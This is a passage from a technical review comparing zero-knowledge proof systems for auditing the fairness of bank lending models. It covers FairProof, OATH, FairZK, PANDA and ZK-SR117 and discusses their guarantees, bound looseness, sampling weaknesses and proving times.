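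Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the offline list grows exponentially, but note that the bank makes it only once and can split the work between machines. That helps with a network of 20 units but not with one of 100. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) put FairProof's limit at about 100 parameters (weights and constants). This fits the published experiments, in which the (8,2) network, with 14 inputs and two outputs, would have 144 parameters.

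The bank probably does not need the full list. The online checks use representative points only for the polytopes and facets that the search reaches, so the bank could find each point during the search and prove everything online. The proof would be just as convincing. GeoCert does not need a full list either, and Jordan and colleagues ran it on a network with 70 hidden units.

Even with points stored in advance, the search would still be a problem, because it has to examine every polytope nearer than the certificate. In a large network, thousands or millions of polytopes may lie between an applicant and the nearest change of decision, and the bank has to prove several facts about each one. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the number of facets can make FairProof impractical for very large models, and they claim feasibility only for small networks and tabular data. Their conference slides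 list larger models as future work.

FairProof suggests that the bank could certify only the final layers of a large network, but does not test this. The final layers receive the outputs of earlier layers instead of income and gender. By that stage the network may have mixed gender into every number, so there may be no separate sensitive feature to fix in a slice. The certificate would also measure distance between those internal numbers, and the applicant could not translate that distance into a difference in income or debt. For this to work, the bank would also have to prove how far a change in gender or income can move the outputs of the earlier layers.

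## How FairProof compares with other zero-knowledge audits

FairProof's published experiments use networks with at most ten hidden units, so a bank with a larger network needs another kind of proof. Several systems offer one, but each proves something different. Confidential-PROFITT (2023) checks how a decision tree treats the groups in its training data. OATH (2024) compares groups among a model's real customers. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves an upper bound on the gap between groups using only the model's weights and some population statistics. PANDA (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) checks one decision at a time, as FairProof does, but handles far larger networks.

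| System | What it proves | Data it needs | When the bank makes the proof | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Everyone within a stated distance of one applicant gets the same decision | One applicant's details | With each decision | 10 hidden units |
| Confidential-PROFITT | A decision tree keeps within limits on group differences | The bank's training data | Before deployment | Decision trees only |
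| OATH | Two groups have similar approval rates | Customers' real queries | At intervals during deployment | 42.5 million parameters (time estimated, not measured) |
| FairZK | The gap between two groups is below a stated number | Population statistics | Before deployment | 47 million parameters |
| PANDA | One decision stays the same within a chosen distance | One input | For each input | 2.9 million parameters |

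### Training data and live customers

According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, the bank in Confidential-PROFITT trains a decision tree with an algorithm that limits unfairness to a degree the bank can set. The bank commits to the tree and the training data, then proves that the paths of the training points through the tree stay within limits on demographic parity (equal approval rates) or equalized odds (equal error rates). The guarantee assumes that the bank committed to its real training data. It covers that data as a whole, so a refused applicant learns nothing about their own case.

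OATH uses the queries that customers send. Franzese and colleagues published a newer version at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, as *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness*. Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, describe its two phases:

1. Service phase: each customer commits to their query and sensitive features, and the bank commits to its decision. Both sign. This is quick, because the bank does not yet have to prove anything.
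2. Audit phase: the bank proves to an auditor that the approval rates of two groups differ by no more than a set amount. It also proves that its decisions came from the certified model and that its records match the customers'.

Proving the decisions takes the most computation, so OATH proves only a random sample of them. If the bank misreports the gap by ε and the auditor checks v decisions, the auditor catches the error with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/2)^v. Checking 7,600 decisions gives the auditor about a 98% chance of catching a bank that understates the gap by 0.001.

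OATH needs an auditor who stays involved while the bank serves customers, and its guarantee assumes that the bank, the customers and the auditor do not collude, but it can reveal a difference in approval rates. It also works for any yes-or-no classifier whose decisions the bank can prove, whereas FairProof needs a ReLU network. Rathi and colleagues also say that FairProof requires access to the weights and OATH does not. This seems misleading, because only the bank uses the weights in both systems, and in OATH the bank needs them to prove its decisions.

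Published timings for OATH vary widely. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates of 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for LeNet, an image classifier with 62,000 parameters, and 115 days for a network with 42.5 million. They also rebuilt the slowest part of OATH on their own, faster proof system. This version took 5.82 seconds on one laptop core to prove 7,600 decisions by a three-layer network for the Adult dataset. They treat this as a lower bound, but it suggests that much of the original running time came from the proof system rather than OATH's approach to fairness.

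### Comparing pairs of real applicants

Rathi and colleagues, who wrote their paper for a course at MIT, extend OATH to individual fairness. Their audit checks every pair of real queries. If two applicants' non-sensitive features lie within ε of each other, the circuit verifies that both got the same decision. The auditor learns only whether the audit passed, not which pair failed.

This is a weaker guarantee than a certificate for a whole neighbourhood. In the worked example, the bank refused an applicant with x = 1.8 and s = 1, and would have approved the same person with s = 0. The pair audit detects this difference only if someone with s = 0 and a similar x applied in the same period. A correct FairProof certificate covers every possible applicant nearby, including people who never applied. However, the pair audit compares decisions across values of the sensitive feature, which FairProof's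 printed algorithms do not do.

The single bit becomes less useful as the number of applicants grows. Suppose a bank ignores s and approves everyone with x below 2, and the auditor sets ε to 0.1. Applicants at 1.96 and 2.03 get different decisions, so the bank fails. Among thousands of applicants, some pair this close together will almost certainly fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of queries, so 10,000 queries make about 50 million pairs.

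A second test in the project avoids both problems. For each real query, the bank also runs a copy with the sensitive feature flipped and proves that the two decisions match. This would reveal the bank's unequal treatment at x = 1.8 without waiting for a second applicant. Rathi and colleagues call it counterfactual fairness, though it changes only the sensitive input and uses no causal model. The fairness check itself takes little computation, but the bank must prove twice as many decisions.

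Random sampling in the pair audit can also fail to catch a bank that misreports its decisions. Rathi and colleagues argue that a bank hiding a share p of unfair pairs must misreport at least a share √p of its decisions, which a random sample should easily catch. Their argument counts only pairs in which the bank misreports both decisions. Suppose 100 similar applicants apply and the bank refuses one. That applicant belongs to 198 of the 10,000 ordered pairs, or about 2%, so by this argument the bank would have to misreport about 14 decisions to hide them. But it can hide them all by reporting that one applicant as approved. An auditor who checks 10 of the 100 decisions at random would miss the false report 90% of the time.

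### A limit computed from the weights

FairZK does not prove individual decisions. It needs two statistics for each feature: the difference between the two groups' averages, δ, and the largest distance between anyone's value and their own group's average, Δ. Zhang and colleagues suggest taking these from census publications. Someone who holds a private dataset can instead prove them separately, which took 13.6 seconds for the Adult dataset.

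The simplest case is logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. With weights w, the gap between the groups satisfies

gap ≤ 0.25·|w·δ| + 0.5·(|w|·Δ),

where |w| contains the absolute values of the weights. Take one feature with weight 1, group averages that differ by 0.4, and nobody further than 3 from their group's average. The limit is 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6, although a gap between two rates can never exceed 1. Most of it comes from the second term, which would stay at 1.5 even if the two groups were identical. In a deeper network, FairZK applies a similar inequality at every layer, and the excess builds up.

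On the Adult dataset, three networks with true gaps of 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007 have limits of 98.37, 56.99 and 54.79, which are too loose to be informative. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that loose bounds are a pervasive problem and propose using the limits as scores instead. Among networks with the same architecture and population statistics, a lower score went with a smaller gap on all three datasets they tested. They suggest adjusting the score for network size or publishing reference scores from public models.

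The ranking is useful, but the evidence for it is limited to only three networks per dataset. The scores are also a poor measure of the size of a difference. The third Adult network has a gap about 14 times smaller than the second, but its score is only 4% lower. A regulator could not set one threshold for every bank, because a network for the German dataset with a gap of 0.087 scores 2,021.59.

Another problem is that the formula limits the difference between the groups' average output probabilities, which Zhang and colleagues equate with the difference in approval rates. The two can differ greatly when a bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5. If every man scores 0.51 and every woman 0.49, the averages differ by 0.02, but the bank approves all the men and none of the women.

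FairZK's strength is speed. The slowest step is computing the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. The bank does this outside the circuit and supplies the eigenvalues and eigenvectors used to compute the norm. The circuit checks that these match the matrix and that the eigenvectors are at right angles to each other, so the bank cannot leave out the largest eigenvalue. For a network with 47 million parameters, proving took 343 seconds on one laptop core and checking the proof took 16 seconds. The proof was 1,175 MB, compared with an average of less than 200 KB for FairProof, though Zhang and colleagues say that a different commitment scheme would shrink it.

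Zhang and colleagues do not compare these times with FairProof's, because the two systems prove different properties. Their claim to be four orders of magnitude faster than earlier work calls for caution for the same reason. They compare their measured time with the 115-day estimate for OATH. When they ran both methods on the same proof system, FairZK was 12 times faster for the Adult network.

### Larger networks, one decision at a time

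PANDA is the most similar audit to FairProof. The bank chooses a distance ε and proves that the decision stays the same whenever each feature changes by at most ε. The proof follows CROWN, an existing algorithm that finds a range for each hidden unit and bounds the ReLU between two straight lines over that range. CROWN can then bound the output without listing or searching polytopes.

The bank from the worked example illustrates the method for the applicant at x = 0, with s fixed at 1 and ε = 1.4. Here x − 1 lies between −2.4 and 0.4, and over that range h1 is at most (x + 1.4)/7, the straight line that rises from 0 to 0.4. h2 stays at 0 and h3 equals 2. The score is therefore at least 3 − 2(x + 1.4)/7 − 2, which reaches its minimum of 0.2 at x = 1.4. Since this is positive, everyone in the slice within 1.4 of the applicant gets the loan.

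The bank runs CROWN outside the circuit and proves that the lines are valid. For the upper line of a ReLU, the circuit only has to check the two ends of the range, because the ReLU curves upward and cannot cross the line in between. If the lines are too loose, CROWN can fail to certify a stable decision. It also can't prove that a decision is unstable.

Zhong and colleagues criticise FairProof for its exponential-time offline phase and for supporting only ReLU networks. They tested both systems on a single processor core, and wrote their own code for FairProof's offline phase because none had been released.

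| Network | System | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (8,2) | FairProof | 66 s | 0.02 s | 19 KB |
| Adult (8,2) | PANDA | 35 s | 1.21 s | 4 MB |
| MNIST, 20 hidden units | FairProof | did not finish | – | – |
| MNIST, 20 hidden units | PANDA | 23 s | 0.97 s | 3 MB |
| MNIST, 2.9 million parameters, ReLU | PANDA | 226 s | 9.56 s | 17 MB |
| MNIST, 2.9 million parameters, tanh | PANDA | 334 s | 14.31 s | 32 MB |

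On the network with 20 hidden units, FairProof completed its offline phase in 1,908 seconds. Four of five queries then ran for more than an hour without finishing, and the other ran out of memory at 512 GiB.

The result for Adult is less conclusive. It comes from one query, and FairProof's proving time varies widely between applicants. PANDA's time hardly varies for a given network, so its lead would have been larger for an applicant who required a longer search from FairProof. However, the version of PANDA that Zhong and colleagues timed is not zero-knowledge. They expect hiding the weights to multiply the proving time by a small constant, but a factor of two would eliminate PANDA's lead on this network. They also have not proved that rounding is harmless, and PANDA's bounds for the Adult network differed from CROWN's by 12.6%.

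Zhong and colleagues mention fairness in their abstract, but they state and test only robustness. Their proof allows a sensitive feature to change by at most ε, like any other feature. If the bank codes gender as 0 or 1 and sets ε to 0.1, the proof does not cover a change of gender. Although Zhong and colleagues do not try it, the bank could adapt PANDA by proving robustness in every slice and also proving that the applicant gets the same decision in each one. That would give FairProof's guarantee for much larger networks, but would require one proof for each combination of sensitive values.

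Azkaban, a concurrent system by Das and colleagues, applies zero-knowledge proofs to DeepZono, another algorithm for bounding a network's outputs. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban analyzes rounding errors to ensure that a proved claim stays true after rounding, a guarantee that PANDA lacks. They write that PANDA generates proofs faster than Azkaban and that its proofs are much smaller, but they give no figures.

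### Test sets and bank supervision

A bank could also prove its model's answers on a test set and have the circuit compute whatever statistic the auditor wants. ZkAudit, by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, takes a general approach of this kind, with uses such as checking for copyright violations. The proving time depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues proved their small network's decisions on all 45,222 Adult records in about 40 seconds. They cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that takes 15 minutes on GPUs to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 7,600 test cases would take 79 days.

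The design closest to a regulator's use is *ZK-SR117*, which Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) wrote for US bank supervision. They proved the gap in approval rates for 32,768 records from real 2022 mortgage applications, split into 32 batches because a single circuit overflowed beyond a few thousand records. Each batch took under 4 seconds to prove, and the result was within 0.0029 of the true value for the held-out data. They also used the design to prove how well the model's predicted probabilities matched the outcomes, which took about 15 seconds per batch.

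Uddin and colleagues also report that the mortgage data contained a special code that the model processed as an extreme number, which distorted the fairness statistic. A zero-knowledge proof would have certified the distorted figure without revealing the error, so they publish their data-cleaning rules along with the proofs.

Much of the design is still a proposal. Uddin and colleagues implemented and evaluated two of its nine supervisory requirements as statistical proofs. They chose the records using a fixed, published string. A real audit would need an unpredictable string so that the bank could not prepare for the sample. They leave this for later work.

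They also discuss an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, the trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that this hardware can hide a program and its data while certifying which program ran. Programs run there at close to normal speed, and a bank could run FairProof's search without building circuits. However, the auditor would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Uddin and colleagues point to past attacks on Intel's version.

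### Before deployment or with each decision

An audit before deployment can stop an unfair model before it refuses anyone, and the bank has to run it only once. FairProof's total computing time grows with the number of applicants. At the average of 5.28 minutes per proof for Adult (8,2), proofs for 100,000 applicants would take about 8,800 hours, or a year, on one thread.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a July 2026 study, found that audits are unreliable when the model's owner knows the test data in advance. It classed FairProof as unaffected because FairProof uses no reference dataset. But FairProof gives no assurance before deployment, as the study also notes. A regulator who relied on it alone would have to let a bank start lending and then wait for applicants to report small certificates.

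A bank could use the same commitment for both kinds of audit. It would publish one string that commits it to its weights, pass a group-fairness audit on fresh data, and then send each applicant a certificate that refers to that string. Applicants would know that their decisions came from the audited model, and the regulator would have evidence about approval rates that individual certificates cannot provide.
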